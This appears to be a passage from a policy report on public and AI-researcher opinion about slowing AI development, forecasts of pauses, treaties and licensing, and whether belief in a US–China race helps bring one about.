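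Some voters care more than others about international rivalry in AI. In a Public First poll, 44% of 2024 Trump voters favoured a pause and 40% wanted to continue, a gap too small to mean much in a subgroup. Nearly half of them said the United States must not fall behind in AI, even if that meant taking risks.

None of the questions in the table includes a trade-off between caution and jobs or income. The Associated Press poll hints at how people might respond to one that did. Most adults thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Lost growth might therefore be a more persuasive argument against restraint than a Chinese lead. But about eight in ten wanted the government to protect workers, and the many people who expect AI to take jobs may see slower AI as an economic benefit.

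Public opinion in China would matter most for a bargain between China and the United States. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was mainly urban and online, and the survey did not ask how fast AI should develop. Still, the result suggests that the Chinese government faces less public pressure to slow down than the US government does.

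### Whether voters would act on their concern

People answering a poll about AI don't have to weigh it against rent, wages or immigration. In December 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress released a survey of 2,257 likely voters. In it, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less supportive of a Democrat in Congress who backed a bill to block state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. These voters had just answered questions about AI and big technology companies. Some would presumably still back such a candidate if they agreed with the candidate on taxes or abortion.

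Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Few people in the Associated Press poll thought either party handled AI better. A legislator who votes for a strict federal law therefore can't count on the support of everyone who wants caution, and neither party has an obvious reason to make AI its main issue.

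SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts people's stated fear of AI with their use of it. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The fear may still be sincere, since one person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful without making anyone safer. But the results suggest that companies need not expect frightened customers to leave.

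### What AI researchers want

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Experts are also less inclined to slow AI down.

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, published its fourth large survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers they gave in December 2024. The group invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked respondents which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 34% chose a faster rate than the current one, 29% the current rate and 34% a slower rate.

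*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that the question about the speed of AI progress told researchers to assume any change would affect all projects equally. A slowdown would then give rivals no advantage, yet only a third of researchers in the following year's round wanted one, so their disagreement can't be mainly about China or competing companies. Support for slowing had not grown since the 2023 round, when it was about 35%, but the share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

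The same researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 72% wanted more safety research. A researcher can hold these views and still prefer speed, for instance because they expect AI to save many lives or doubt that extra time would make it safer. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

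Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey overstates how many researchers are worried. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate how robust her method is. The survey probably also includes too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less. More than 1,300 employees of those companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, but that number doesn't show what share of the workforce they represent.

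A newer survey is too small to settle whether opinion has moved. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced AI slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently based on the same survey. Even a random sample of this size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the survey is weak evidence that most researchers now want restraint.

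### Forecasts of restraint

People can want a pause and still think it will never happen. Forecasts of restraint are only useful if they define the event precisely. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have fulfilled a forecast that "a leading developer will pause frontier training in 2026", but not a forecast that every leading developer would stop for six months. Forecasts about treaties need the same precision, because states can sign a treaty that never comes into force, like the 1996 nuclear test ban.

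A forecast of federal licensing would also need a definition of a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits rather than permission to train a model. Amodei's proposal is closer to licensing because a regulator could block a training run.

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts, who predicted how countries would share and govern frontier AI by 2035. Almost all of them thought governments were failing to keep pace, but they disagreed about most other things, according to *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Their pessimism is informative, but none of the surveys described here gives a dependable probability for a six-month pause, a binding treaty or a federal licensing law.

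Forecasters' record on AI is also poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters may well do better on a treaty, which is closer to what they usually predict. But the chance of a treaty depends partly on how fast AI advances. It isn't clear whether faster progress makes a treaty more or less likely, because it frightens governments but also makes AI look more valuable to them.

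### Whether belief in a race helps to cause one

Forecasts about restraint can affect whether it happens. If two governments hear that a treaty between them has almost no chance, neither has much reason to prepare for one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a broader version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way.

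The model by Roussel and colleagues shows when this could happen. Suppose each state thinks that losing control of superintelligence would be five times as bad as safe supremacy would be good. With the payoffs given earlier, a state does better to pause if it thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that its rival will pause. If two states both put the chance at 25%, they will pause. If a gloomy forecast lowers both estimates to 15%, both will race, and the forecast will seem to have been right. But expecting a race can cause one only while the states face an assurance game, because otherwise their expectations of each other don't change what they do.

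Some historical evidence supports this. Mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress motivated both the American missile build-up of the late 1950s and Einstein's support for the atomic bomb. But rivals can also arm without believing that the race is close. After 1945, the United States kept making atomic bombs even though many American officials thought the Soviet Union was years away from having one.

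The experiments are suggestive at best. Domingos and Han's players seemed to copy a rival's unsafe choices, and sharing expectations helped groups in one collective-risk game. None of these experimenters ran a direct test, which would involve telling some players that everybody always races and seeing whether they became less careful than the rest.

The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll presented five versions of the argument that "we" should build powerful AI before China does, and a majority rejected each one. But the beliefs of the people who run AI companies matter more. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and think things would be worse if they stopped.

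Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doubts that this belief leaves companies with no choice. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told Reuters companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, companies may be using "somebody else will build it" partly as an excuse for what they want to do anyway.

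A company's response when a rival slows down can help show whether competitive pressure is a cause or an excuse. After Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, OpenAI proposed common limits but did not delay its own training. That fits Irving's suspicion, though OpenAI may have doubted that the delay was real or thought it too short to change anything. Anthropic's decision supports him more directly, since the company chose to delay without a promise from anyone else.
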